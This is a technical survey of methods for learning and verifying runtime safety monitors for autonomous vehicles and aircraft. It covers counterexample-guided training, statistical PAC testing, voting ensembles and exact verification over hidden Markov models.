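Step 4 is the conformance test. Unlike the W-method, it has no known automaton to compare against, so passing it can support at most a statistical claim about runs drawn from the same Scenic program.

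False alarms are harder to detect than missed ones. If the monitor is connected to the brakes, an alarm stops the car and no collision follows, whether or not the alarm was justified. Torfah and colleagues, who had sketched such a loop in 2021, proposed simulating the system with and without the monitor. Cluitmans found that this fails in Scenic when the driver's behaviour is partly random. A car that brakes uses fewer random numbers, so the next scene starts from a different point in the sequence and the two simulations no longer correspond. Letting the monitor record its alarms without acting on them would help, at least during the rounds that collect counterexamples.

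### How counterexamples change the training data

Dangerous situations are rare in most simulations. If a monitor fails only on long patches of skid marks, most new runs contain no examples that would correct it, and a learner that minimizes total error may never fit the few that do. Adding the failures to the training data gives them more weight in each round, until ignoring them adds more to the total error than fitting them does.

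The result is a training set that no longer reflects how often things happen. This does no harm where the observations determine the outcome. Where they don't, it can turn a correct monitor into a wrong one. Take the icy road again, with a horizon of zero and a missed alarm that costs three times as much as a false one. Suppose every round includes 1,000 runs that produce the trace "dry, icy". In 100 of them the car is off the road. The correct verdict is no alarm, because the risk of 1/10 is below 1/4. The loop, however, adds only the runs on which the monitor's verdict and the outcome disagree:

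| Monitor | Safe copies of "dry, icy" in the data | Unsafe copies | Unsafe share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 100 | 10% | no alarm |
| Second | 900 | 200 | 18% | no alarm |
| Third | 900 | 300 | 25% | no alarm |
| Fourth | 900 | 400 | 31% | alarm |
| Fifth | 1,800 | 400 | 18% | no alarm |

The first monitor was right, but its 100 unlucky runs count as missed alarms and go back into the data. After three rounds, the learner switches to an alarm. The next test produces 900 false alarms, and the learner switches back. From then on, every fourth monitor raises the alarm, and the loop never settles. If the tester returned all 1,000 runs each time, the share of unlucky runs would stay at 10% and the verdict would stay correct, but most of the new data would be repetition. Another solution is to judge each verdict by the average outcome of many runs with the same trace, which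 is feasible only if traces repeat often enough.

The mix of safe and unsafe training examples directly affects decision trees. The usual algorithm splits the data where doing so most reduces the Gini impurity, the chance that two randomly drawn examples have different labels. This impurity is about 0.1 when 5% of the examples are unsafe and 0.5 when half are. Since each batch of counterexamples shifts these values, Cluitmans retrained the tree from scratch in every round.

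### A parked car in three scenarios

Cluitmans tested the loop on a simulated car that has to avoid a parked one, using Scenic for all the data, without VerifAI. The monitor received the distances from the car's two front corners to the parked car, how fast these distances changed, and the steering angle. It used the last five time steps to predict a collision ten steps, or one second, ahead. An alarm made the car brake. Each scenario went through 50 rounds of 2,000 new runs each.

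Cluitmans could not count false alarms and instead measured the share of runs with an alarm and the share with a collision. The two shares must be interpreted together because a monitor that always raises an alarm prevents every collision by keeping the car from driving.

In the first scenario, the cars collide exactly when they start in the same lane, and the monitor's inputs include whether they share a lane. The learned tree tested only that condition and no collisions occurred, which shows little more than that the program works.

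The second scenario removed the lane information and let the car change lanes by accident. The first tree had 133 nodes. In round 19 the tree grew by about 70 nodes, and around the same time the share of runs with a collision fell to almost zero, while the share with an alarm stayed roughly constant. Every collision during the 50 rounds happened because the monitor had not raised the alarm a full second ahead, which would have given the car enough time to brake.

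Refinement made the monitors worse in the third scenario, where the car pulls out of a parking space behind the other car and has to steer much more. The early monitors caused few alarms and allowed few collisions. Towards the end, close to 100% of runs had an alarm in some rounds. Cluitmans blames overfitting to the violations in the training data. An imbalance in the returned counterexamples could produce the same pattern, because a missed alarm shows up as a collision while a false alarm causes braking that hides the error. But the second scenario had the same imbalance without the same result, so this is at most part of the explanation. Anyone who runs this loop should keep the earlier monitors, because the last one may not be the best.

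### Trees or temporal logic

Decision trees are quick to train, and small ones are easy to read. However, Nesterini and colleagues write that the trees learned in the 2022 framework had hundreds of nodes and were hard to interpret. This is partly because a decision tree does not represent time. It treats each reading in the window as a separate input, so a rule such as "alarm after ten consecutive steps over skid marks" takes a chain of ten tests, one for each step.

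Signal temporal logic (STL) can express the same rule with a single operator. Its formulas combine conditions on measured values with operators such as "always" and "eventually", which can be limited to a time interval. A formula's robustness on a trace is a number that measures how far the trace is from the border between satisfying and violating the formula, much like the scores in VerifAI.

Nesterini and colleagues learn short STL formulas that describe safe behaviour, and their monitor predicts danger when the trace violates them. The user first specifies a grammar, which determines the observations and operators that a formula may contain. The program draws a random formula with at most seven operators and conditions, leaving its numbers blank, and then chooses the numbers that best fit the training data. Next it replaces a random part of the formula and fits the numbers again. It always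 keeps a change that lowers the cost. It keeps a change that raises the cost with probability

exp(−(increase in cost) / T)

where T starts high and falls over time. Early on, this lets the search escape from formulas that are better than their neighbours but still poor. The method is called simulated annealing, and here it stops after at most 50 changes.

The cost function is designed for data in which danger is rare. For each of the two types of error, it adds up

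- the share of runs misclassified, out of all safe runs for false alarms and all unsafe runs for missed ones
- half the average robustness of those runs, ignoring its sign, so that confident errors cost more
- a penalty of 2 if the share is above 0.7

Suppose 5% of the runs are unsafe. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right on 95% of the runs but misses every unsafe one, so its cost is at least 3. A monitor that is wrong on a fifth of the safe runs and a fifth of the unsafe runs is right on only 80% of them, but its cost is at most 1.4.

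Nesterini and colleagues compared the methods on two driving tasks simulated with Scenic, VerifAI and the robot simulator Webots. In the first, a car uses a camera to follow another car through intersections, and a dark box by the road can mislead it. The specification requires a distance between 5 and 15 from the car ahead. In the second, a car has to detect three traffic cones around a broken-down vehicle and change lanes before touching them. Each task had 2,000 training runs and 400 test runs. About 15% of the runs were unsafe in the first task and 5% in the second. The monitors had to predict a violation 100 simulation steps ahead.

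The table compares a monitor that adds up the robustness values of ten STL formulas with one that takes a majority vote of decision trees. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, recall is the share of unsafe runs that led to an alarm, and the F1 score combines the two.

| Task and monitor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car, STL formulas | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 16 hours |
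| Following a car, decision trees | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 hour |
| Traffic cones, STL formulas | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.3 hours |
| Traffic cones, decision trees | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 hours |

In the car-following runs, the trees classified every run as safe and missed all 69 unsafe ones, while the formulas caught 53 on average. In the runs with cones, the trees had higher accuracy than the formulas even though they missed nearly every unsafe run, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a monitor.

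However, the comparison doesn't establish that formulas are better than trees. Nesterini and colleagues also tested two older methods that learn STL formulas, and these failed as badly as the trees. One returned the formula "true", which every run satisfies. The failed methods all minimized the overall share of misclassified runs, which Nesterini and colleagues suggest is the likely cause. Torfah and colleagues had biased their TaxiNet trees towards false alarms, and those trees did raise alarms when the aircraft was in danger. The trees in the comparison also used windows of only 15 steps, the longest setting at which training finished, while runs in the first task averaged 1,748 steps. A fairer test would give trees the new cost function and longer windows.

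The formulas have a clearer advantage in size. The trees had between 100 and 200 nodes in the first task and between 30 and 120 in the second. One formula for following a car requires that, at some point after step 321, the number of black pixels in the image falls below 38 and stays there. This fits the intuition that a safe car doesn't get too close to a black object. A formula for the cones was much less readable at first, because it included the impossible condition that the image contain fewer than zero orange pixels. Without that condition, it requires that the second-largest object the network has detected keep reaching a certain size. In the unsafe runs, the network had probably not yet recognised all the cones.

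Both formulas are simpler than they look, because on a finite recording "eventually always" and "always eventually" both mean that the condition holds at the last step. The cone formula therefore depends only on the latest image. The pixel formula does too, but it also requires the recording to be longer than 321 steps. A monitor that applied the pixel formula from the start of a drive would raise the alarm throughout the first 321 steps, regardless of the images.

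The test did not reveal this because each formula gave one verdict per run, 100 steps before the end. The scores don't measure how often the alarm would sound over a whole drive, as Cluitmans's alarm rate does. They also don't measure how many collisions the alarms would prevent, since the monitors judged recorded runs and could not brake. With a horizon of 50 steps, the cone monitor made no errors, but Nesterini and colleagues suspect that 50 steps may be too few to avoid the crash.

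## What passing a random test proves, and what voting monitors add

The 2022 learning loop stops when a monitor does well enough on newly simulated runs. Such a result can give a statistical guarantee about runs that nobody has simulated, if the test runs are random and were not used to learn the monitor.

### A test without a single error

Suppose a simulator draws traces at random, each independently of the others, and a monitor gives the wrong verdict on a share e of them. Its verdict on one trace is right with probability 1 − e, and its verdicts on n traces are all right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is greater than some limit ε, then

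P(no error in n tests) < (1 − ε)^n

With ε = 1%, the right-hand side drops below 5% at n = 299. If a monitor passes 299 tests, we can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its error is at most 1%. Making the same claim with 99% confidence requires 459 tests.

The 95% is the chance that the test rejects a monitor with an error just above 1%, not the chance that a monitor that passes is good. Suppose a developer submits 100 such monitors and one perfect monitor. About five of the 100 will pass, along with the perfect one, so most of the monitors that pass are bad.

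The calculation works for any kind of monitor, including decision trees, formulas and neural networks. Unlike the W-method, a random test needs no limit on the number of states in the black box, but it assumes that the traces in operation come from the same distribution as the test traces. Basic conformal prediction, a related technique for attaching error bounds to predictions, makes a similar assumption.

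Leslie Valiant introduced this kind of guarantee into learning theory in 1984. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls a learner's result probably approximately correct (PAC) if its error is below ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The 299 tests correspond to ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

Angluin's example of a secret string of n binary digits shows how much weaker a PAC guarantee is than exact correctness. A learner that can only propose strings may need 2^n − 1 proposals to find the secret string, which is 1,023 for ten digits. For a PAC result, the learner needs only random examples, and their number grows in proportion to n. If the secret string is not among them, the learner may name any other string that is also missing. That answer is wrong, but both strings are probably so rare that the mistake hardly ever matters.

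Showing that an error rate is very low takes many tests. For 95% confidence, the number of tests n is roughly 3/ε, so a limit of one error in a billion traces takes about three billion tests. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

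### Tests that allow some errors

Even a correct monitor will fail a test that compares its verdicts with what happened to the simulated system. On the icy road with a horizon of zero, the correct monitor raises an alarm while the car is still on the road in 9 out of 40 three-reading runs (22.5%). Its final verdict disagrees with the outcome in those runs, so it has practically no chance of getting through 299 runs without a disagreement.

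In this case the test has to estimate the error. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far the share of errors in n independent tests, ê, is likely to be from the true share e:

P(|ê − e| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

For an estimate within 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, t is 0.05 and the right-hand side may be at most 0.01, which gives n = 1,060. If a monitor disagrees with the outcome in 240 of 1,060 runs, its true error is between about 18% and 28%.

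Because t is squared, an estimate within 1 point takes 25 times as many runs, or 26,492. When errors are rare, an exact calculation needs fewer runs than the inequality does. For example, a single error in 473 tests still supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate at 95% confidence.

The icy-road monitor's estimated error is 22.5%, which is also the lowest error any monitor could achieve. For this reason, a PAC guarantee for learning from noisy outcomes usually limits the gap L − L_opt, where L is the error of the learned monitor and L_opt is the error of the best monitor in the permitted class.

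The same inequality gives the amount of training data needed. Suppose the class contains 1,000 monitors and the learner picks the one with the fewest errors on the training runs. If every estimate is within 2.5 points of the truth, the chosen monitor is at most 5 points worse than the best. All 1,000 estimates must be this accurate at once, so each may fail with a probability of only 0.05/1,000, which takes 8,478 runs. Reducing the gap from 5 points to 1 takes about 212,000 runs.

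### Testing again after every correction

A counterexample-guided loop tests many monitors, and each round is another chance for a bad one to pass. Suppose every monitor in the first ten rounds has an error rate just above 1%, and each round uses 299 tests. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Angluin solves this by making the tests longer from round to round. Round i may wrongly accept a bad monitor with probability at most δ/2^i. These probabilities add up to no more than δ, however many rounds there are. Setting (1 − ε)^q ≤ δ/2^i and solving for the number of tests q gives the schedule, which *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) presents in this form:

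q_i = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2), rounded up

| Round | Permitted chance of accepting a bad monitor | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 369 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 439 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 647 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 993 |

Under Angluin's schedule, ten full rounds take 6,813 tests, though a round can end as soon as it finds an error. According to *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023), the total grows with the square of the number of rounds. If the developer fixes the number of rounds beforehand, giving each round an equal share of δ takes fewer tests. With 50 rounds, as in Cluitmans's experiment, each would need 688 tests, whereas Angluin's schedule reaches 3,766 in round 50.

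L* doesn't need a limit on the number of rounds if a finite automaton can give all the correct verdicts, because the number of states then limits the number of counterexamples. Otherwise the loop may never stop, so *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) adds a maximum number of rounds. A monitor returned only because the rounds ran out has failed its latest test and has no guarantee.

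The schedule also requires fresh traces in every round, because the calculation assumes that the monitor was fixed before the tests were drawn. In the extreme case, a monitor could store the 299 old traces with their correct verdicts, never raise an alarm on any other trace, and still be certain to pass the old test. Since the loop adds counterexamples to the training data, reusing the test traces would reward this kind of memorizing.

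Traces from a targeted search don't count as random tests either. VerifAI's falsification methods produce traces that are neither independent nor distributed as they would be in operation, so the fraction that reveals errors doesn't estimate how often the monitor errs in operation. Even if none reveal errors, the formula (1 − ε)^n doesn't apply, because the search may have missed the traces on which the monitor errs.

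Targeted search is still better than random testing for finding errors to correct. A developer can run as many search rounds as the budget allows and then give the resulting monitor a fresh random test. Only the random tests count as rounds in the schedule.

### When danger is rare

If 0.5% of traces are unsafe, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 0.5%. It meets a 1% error limit even though it misses every unsafe trace. A random sample of 299 traces has about a 22% chance of containing no unsafe trace, in which case the monitor passes the test without an error.

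The remedy is to test missed alarms separately. A monitor has to raise an alarm on 299 random unsafe traces in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of unsafe traces. If one random run in 200 is unsafe, collecting those 299 traces takes about 59,800 runs on average.

Published test sets are much smaller. Nesterini and colleagues' traffic-cone monitor made no errors in 400 test runs at its shorter horizon, but only about 20 of those runs were unsafe. Even with all 20 detected, the missed-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Van der Maas and Junges later found missed alarms in monitors that random testing had accepted.

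The developer could shorten the test by making dangerous conditions more frequent in the Scenic program. The result would then apply to the altered mix of conditions, unless the calculation weights each run to correct for the change.

The false alarm rate is easier to test than the miss rate because safe traces are plentiful, but it needs a stricter limit. If a monitor misses 1% of the unsafe traces and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones, about two thirds of its alarms are false.

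### Voting as insurance against a bad monitor

Even with ample training data, a PAC learner may draw an unrepresentative sample and return a bad monitor, with probability up to δ. In *Learning Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains* (*Runtime Verification*, 2023), Torfah, Joshi and colleagues address this risk by learning several monitors and combining them. They also hope to avoid the large training sets that small ε and δ require, since the ensemble might make up for its members' weaknesses.

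In one version, the monitors take a majority vote. For n monitors, each with the same PAC guarantee, they prove that the expected error is at most

2 · [L_opt + ε + δ + γ + e^(−γ²n) · ((1 − γ)(L_opt + ε) + 1)]

for whichever γ between 0 and 1 − δ makes the value smallest. The proof calls a monitor strong if its error is within ε of the best possible. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of strong monitors is unlikely to fall more than γ below 1 − δ. The proof then assumes that all the other monitors are always wrong, and this limits the average error of the members. Finally it doubles the average. At least half the members have to be wrong on a trace for the vote to be wrong, so the vote can err at most twice as often as the average member.

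Torfah, Joshi and colleagues describe the bound as falling exponentially with the number of monitors and linearly with the risk of each. But the exponential decline affects only the last term, and the rest approaches 2(L_opt + ε + δ). If all three quantities are 5%, the bound works out as follows:

| Monitors | Bound on the expected error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 147% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 46% |
| no limit | 30% |

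A single monitor with the same guarantee has an expected error of at most 14.5%, since it is strong with probability 95% and its error is at most 100% otherwise. The expected error of the average member is the same in an ensemble of any size, so doubling 14.5% gives a bound of 29% for every n. This is lower than every value in the table. The decline with n therefore comes from the method of proof, and the theorem does not show that adding monitors helps.

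The other version selects one monitor from the ensemble. Its published bound has δ − γ where the proof's steps give δ + γ, and this sign error makes the bound negative for large ensembles. With the correct sign, the bound approaches L_opt + ε + δ, which is again no better than the guarantee for a single monitor.

There is a simpler and better argument for selecting the best of several monitors. If each of three independently trained monitors has a 5% chance of being bad, the chance that all three are bad is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A fresh test that reliably identifies the best of the three would therefore remove nearly all the risk of an unlucky training sample, but it would not reduce L_opt, the error of the best monitor in the class.

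### Separate training, shared errors

Voting can do better than selection if the monitors make different mistakes. Take three monitors that each err on 10% of traces:

| How the errors overlap | Error of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| No two monitors ever err on the same trace | 0% |
| The errors are independent | 2.8% |
| All three err on the same traces | 10% |
| Errors always occur in exactly two monitors at once | 15% |

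The 2.8% is the probability that exactly two of them err, 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, plus the probability that all three do, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves more generally that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows.

In the last row, the two monitors in each pair are both wrong on 5% of traces, and the vote is worse than any single monitor. With larger ensembles, the vote's error rate can come close to 20%, so the factor of two in the proof cannot be lowered in general. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) confirms that some ensembles reach that factor. The paper also describes a condition, called competence, that guarantees the vote is better than the average member. Roughly, it excludes ensembles whose narrow majorities are wrong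 more often than right.

The 2023 theorem assumes that the monitors learn from independent samples. It assumes nothing about whether they err on the same traces, and training them separately doesn't guarantee that they won't. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested a similar assumption about software, that programs written by separate teams fail independently. Engineers had hoped this was true because it would make a vote among the programs very reliable. As Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, recounts the experiment, 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same requirements, and each program went through a million tests. Many of the programs failed on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

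Learned monitors have even more in common than those programs. In the 2023 experiment, they used the same observations, learning algorithm and simulator. When the observations don't contain enough information, every good monitor makes the same mistake. For example, a hundred correct icy-road monitors with a horizon of zero would all be wrong about the same one car in ten after "dry, icy".

*When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) gives a rough estimate of how much such overlap matters. If the correlation between any two voters is λ, a large group behaves like about 1/λ independent ones. That is ten voters at a correlation of 0.1, but fewer than two at 0.7, even if the ensemble has a hundred members. The estimate is only a guide because it applies the central limit theorem outside the conditions under which the theorem holds.

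### A hundred decision trees in a driving simulator

Torfah, Joshi and colleagues tried both versions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network estimated the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and a controller used that estimate to steer. The network was trained on 99,000 images from a limited range of weather and times of day. The monitor determined when to switch to a safe controller, which used the true distance.

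The monitors were decision trees that predicted a collision or lane departure ten steps ahead. Their input covered the last 15 steps and included rain, cloud, sun angle, radar readings and nearby turns or junctions. Each of the 100 trees learned from 50 simulated runs of 500 steps. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees, and the test consisted of 500 further runs.

The majority vote had lower rates of both missed and false alarms than the average tree, and both rates fell as the ensemble grew. The plots show this trend, but the exact rates are not in the text. The time to compute a verdict grew in proportion to the number of trees and stayed small even with 100 trees.

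They selected a single tree by Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among options of unknown quality. The program keeps a probability distribution for each tree's success rate. In each round it draws a number from every distribution, tests the tree with the highest number on one random window of data, and updates that tree's distribution. Good trees therefore get more and more of the trials. The search ends when the same tree has led for 1,000 consecutive rounds and the uncertainty about its success rate is small enough. With 40 trees, this took 10,087 rounds under a strict limit on the uncertainty and 2,221 under a looser one.

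The selected tree usually made fewer errors than the average tree. It also had a lower error rate than the neural network driving without a monitor. This comparison is useful when danger is rare, because driving without a monitor is the same as having one that never raises an alarm. In a few cases the search chose a tree that was no better than average. Larger ensembles didn't improve the result, probably because the search had already found a good tree among the first 20.

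The 500 test runs produced 234,500 windows, but windows from the same run overlap and share the same weather and road, so they are not independent tests. If each run counts as one test, Hoeffding's inequality gives each error rate a margin of 7.3 percentage points at 99% confidence. Treating the windows as independent would wrongly shrink the margin to 0.3 points. Differences between monitors may be more reliable than the individual error rates, since all the monitors were tested on the same runs.

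The full ensemble also learned from 5,000 training runs, while the average tree in the comparison learned from 50. The experiment did not test one tree trained on all 5,000 runs, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from voting and how much from the additional data.

### Choosing by context

A vote can also overrule the only monitor that is right. Suppose two of three monitors learned only from dry-weather data and the third from rain data. On a wet road, the first two may outvote the third, even though it is the only one with relevant training data. Selecting one monitor for all conditions doesn't solve this, because no single monitor is best in all of them.

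*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, including Torfah and Seshia, 2026) argues that averaging the outputs of several controllers can make a car less safe if each controller is reliable only in some conditions. Its monitor instead uses the current context, such as the weather or the time of day, to choose the controller with the lowest predicted chance of violating the specification. If it predicts that none of them is safe enough, it switches to a fail-safe controller.

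The learner repeatedly picks a context and a controller, runs the simulation, and records whether a violation occurred. It uses these results to estimate each controller's risk in each context. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues report that this approach gave better safety and performance in two simulated driving scenarios than methods that ignore the context.

Their guarantee limits the regret, the largest difference across all contexts between the violation probability of the chosen controller and that of the best available one. It assumes that each controller's violation probability is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the context variables. If the amount of rain is the only context variable, such a function cannot represent a controller that is safe in light rain but fails in both dry weather and heavy rain.

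## Replacing the test with a proof, 2021 to 2025

A monitor can pass 100,000 random tests and still miss a dangerous trace that occurs once in a million runs. Ruling out such misses requires a mathematical model of the system, its surroundings and its sensors. If that model is a hidden Markov model (HMM), a program can search all traces up to a maximum length for one on which the monitor gives the wrong verdict. If a complete search finds none, the monitor is correct for that model up to that length.

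### Calculating the risk of one trace

With an HMM, a program can answer a membership query by forward filtering. At each new reading, the filter updates the state probabilities using the model's transition probabilities, multiplies each by the probability that the state produces the reading, and rescales them to sum to 1.

Junges and colleagues use a Markov decision process (MDP) when some choices have no known probability, such as whether the ground vehicle in the landing example waits. An MDP combines random moves with such choices. A scheduler is a rule that makes these choices, and the trace risk is the highest value any scheduler can produce.

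In their example, the perception module reports the vehicle at R and then at M. Under one scheduler, the vehicle is now at R with probability 4/13 and at M with probability 9/13. The next report places it at L. If the scheduler keeps making the same choice, the chance that the vehicle is really at M is about 1 in 10,000. If it makes a different choice in one of the two states, the chance is nearly 3%. The readings don't show which scheduler is right, so the filter has to keep every probability distribution that a scheduler could produce.

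The filter can drop distributions that are mixtures of others, because a mixture is never riskier than its riskiest component. But Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states for which the filter must still keep 2^n distributions, which is more than a million for 41 states. They also prove that for some models, dropping any one distribution would make the monitor underestimate the risk on some continuation of the trace. Setting small probabilities to zero also fails, because the monitor may then conclude that a possible reading cannot occur.

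Their alternative starts from the complete trace:

1. It copies the model once for each reading, so that every state also records the step.
2. After the last step, each state leads to a "danger" state with a probability equal to its risk (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and otherwise to a "safe" state.
3. If a state produces a different reading from the one in the trace, the run goes back to the start.

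The probability p of eventually reaching "danger" is the trace risk. Take "dry, icy, icy" on the icy road. Out of 40 attempts, on average 13 reach "danger", 9 reach "safe", and 18 restart because the third reading is dry. This gives

p = 13/40 + (18/40) · p

and so p = 13/22, the same value as from Bayes' rule. In a model with open choices, the program looks for the scheduler that makes p as large as possible. Linear programming solves this problem in time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the trace. The drawback is that the unrolled model grows with every reading.

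Junges and colleagues tried both methods on 50 random traces per model, with a limit of one second for each risk value. The table shows how many traces each method got through up to the hundredth reading:

| Model | States | Filter | Restart method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
| Landing aircraft, sensor with two internal states | 20,232 | 0 | 50 |
| Two robots, one with a hidden direction of travel | 377,101 | 50 | 49 |
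| Two robots, limited view | 2,161 | 1 | 50 |

The filter handled the largest model but failed on almost every trace from the smallest. Its success depends more on how many states remain possible after a trace than on the model's total number of states.

### Labels from risk instead of outcomes

Training labels that compare a trace's calculated risk with the threshold are also better than labels based on the outcome of a simulated run. Even a correct monitor often disagrees with simulated outcomes, but with risk-based labels it can pass a test without error, and unlucky runs no longer push the learner towards the wrong verdict.

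Junges and Seshia, again with Torfah, built a learning framework on this idea in 2024. Their program answers a membership query by estimating the risk of the trace from an MDP. The learner fits a decision tree to the labelled traces, and a conformance test on sampled traces replaces the equivalence query. They report initial results in which the method learned accurate monitors for a set of benchmarks from autonomous systems.

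Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber‐Physical Systems*, a set of workshop slides, states the learning problem in general form. The monitor should raise an alarm on a trace τ exactly when

Σ d(π) · μ(π)(τ) · r(π) > λ

Here d(π) is the probability of the system path π, μ(π)(τ) is the probability that this path produces the trace τ, r(π) is the path's risk, and λ is the threshold. The printed formula omits a step: the sum must be divided by the probability of τ to give the trace risk. Without this division, the sum can be small just because the trace is rare. For "dry, icy, dry, icy, icy", the trace risk is 13/22 but the sum is only about 0.15, so a monitor that used the printed formula would fail to raise the alarm.

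To sample from an MDP, the tester must also assume probabilities for choices that have none. In their 2021 experiments, Junges and colleagues made every available action equally likely. Real drivers may choose differently, in which case the error rate in the test is a poor estimate of the error rate on the road.

### Turning correctness into a search

Van der Maas and Junges replaced the sampling with a proof in 2025. Their model is a hidden Markov model (HMM), so every choice must be given a probability, and their monitor is a finite automaton. A correct automaton always exists because there are only finitely many traces up to a maximum length, but going through them one by one is usually infeasible. The check for missed alarms therefore applies the restart method to a trace that is not yet known.

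As an example, take the icy road with a horizon of zero, a threshold of 0.25 and traces of exactly three readings. The monitor under examination is faulty and waits for three icy readings in a row before it raises the alarm. The check has four steps:

1. **Combine the model and the monitor.** Each state of the combined model pairs a state of the car with a memory state of the monitor, such as "on ice, one icy reading so far". The car's state determines the reading, and the reading determines the monitor's next state. Each pair therefore shows whether the alarm is on.
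2. **Unroll the combined model to the maximum length.** After the last step, a pair with the alarm off leads to "danger" or "safe" according to its risk. A pair with the alarm on cannot belong to a missed alarm, so runs that end there restart.
3. **Let a policy choose the readings.** A policy is a rule that picks the next reading at each step. If the car produces that reading, the run continues. Otherwise it restarts.
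4. **Search for a policy that reaches "danger" with a probability above the threshold.** The policy that picks "icy" twice does so with probability 13/22. Its choices spell out the missed alarm "dry, icy, icy".

The policy has to pick the same reading in all states that belong to the same step. If it could use the car's true state, it could distort the result by selectively restarting runs. For example, it could make the trace "dry, icy, icy" look safer by picking "dry" as the third reading whenever the car is already off the road after the second. A car off the road never produces that reading, so the run always restarts and drops out of the calculation. Half of the remaining runs then end on the road, whereas the true share is 9/22.

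Van der Maas and Junges enforce this rule by giving all states of one step the same colour and allowing one choice per colour. Dropping the rule would make the check faster but less precise. If no policy that uses the true states can exceed the threshold, then no trace can, but if some policy does exceed it, there may still be no missed alarm. Earlier work on systems with imprecisely timed observations used this kind of overestimate. The search with colours is exact, and the program PAYNT runs it with heuristics that avoid trying every policy.

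The policy first picks a trace length. Shorter traces enter the same unrolled model at a later step, so a single search covers all lengths up to the maximum.

The check for false alarms keeps the pairs with the alarm on and searches for a trace with low risk. It maximizes the probability of reaching "safe" rather than minimizing the probability of reaching "danger", which a policy could bring to zero by restarting forever. With a threshold of 0.25, a false alarm is a trace that ends safely with a probability above 0.75.

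### Why the search is hard

Calculating the risk of a given trace is easy, but finding out whether any trace exceeds the threshold is hard. Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking a monitor's correctness is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because every incorrect monitor has a short counterexample, a trace on which its verdict is wrong, and running the monitor and calculating the trace's risk quickly confirms the error. Nobody knows of equally short evidence that works for every correct monitor. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in coNP, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for all the others.

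The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of finding values for true/false variables that make a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y", all of which must hold. Van der Maas and Junges turn it into an HMM whose first move selects a clause at random, and no reading reveals which. The model then produces a random value for each variable as a reading. The run ends in danger if these values satisfy the selected clause.

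A complete trace shows all the values, so the only remaining uncertainty is which clause the first move selected. All clauses are equally likely, and therefore

trace risk = number of satisfied clauses / number of clauses

A trace with risk 1 exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies the whole formula. So if a monitor never raises an alarm and the threshold is just below 1, checking that monitor for missed alarms decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

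A small example has the three clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y". Each of the four possible choices of values for x and y satisfies exactly two of them, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Every trace has a risk of 2/3.

The same construction shows that even approximating the highest risk is hard. The riskiest trace corresponds to the values that satisfy the most clauses. For clauses with three variables, a random choice of values satisfies 7/8 of them on average, and Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better result unless P = NP. A fast check therefore cannot always distinguish a model in which some trace has risk 1 from one in which no trace has a risk much above 7/8.

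These results concern the worst case. The models engineers use in practice may be easier, so van der Maas and Junges built a tool to find out.

### Sampling first, then the proof

The tool, ToVer, uses L* as its learner, the forward filter for membership queries and the new search for equivalence queries. It first tests each proposed monitor on up to 100 random traces for each of the two thresholds, and searches for missed and false alarms only if these traces reveal no error. It works in this order because random traces quickly find the many errors in early monitors, whereas the search always has to build the combined model first.

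L* needs a definite answer to every membership query, even in the band between the two thresholds, where either verdict is acceptable. ToVer therefore labels traces with a third threshold inside the band. The search then checks only traces outside the band. In one set of experiments, the monitor had to raise an alarm above a risk of 0.35 and stay silent below 0.1, and ToVer labelled traces with a threshold of 0.3. In the other set, all three thresholds were 0.3.

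A band lets the loop stop at a simpler monitor, but within the band that monitor can flag a safer trace and pass a riskier one. One monitor for the landing aircraft raises an alarm on a trace with a risk of about 0.10 but raises no alarm on another with a risk of 0.34. Users who object to this need a narrower band.

### What sampling missed

Van der Maas and Junges compared ToVer with a version of the same learner that used only random tests, up to 100,000 for each equivalence query. The benchmarks were small versions of the 2021 models, several versions of the icy road, and the board game Snakes and Ladders. The monitors learned from random tests alone missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks and raised no false alarms.

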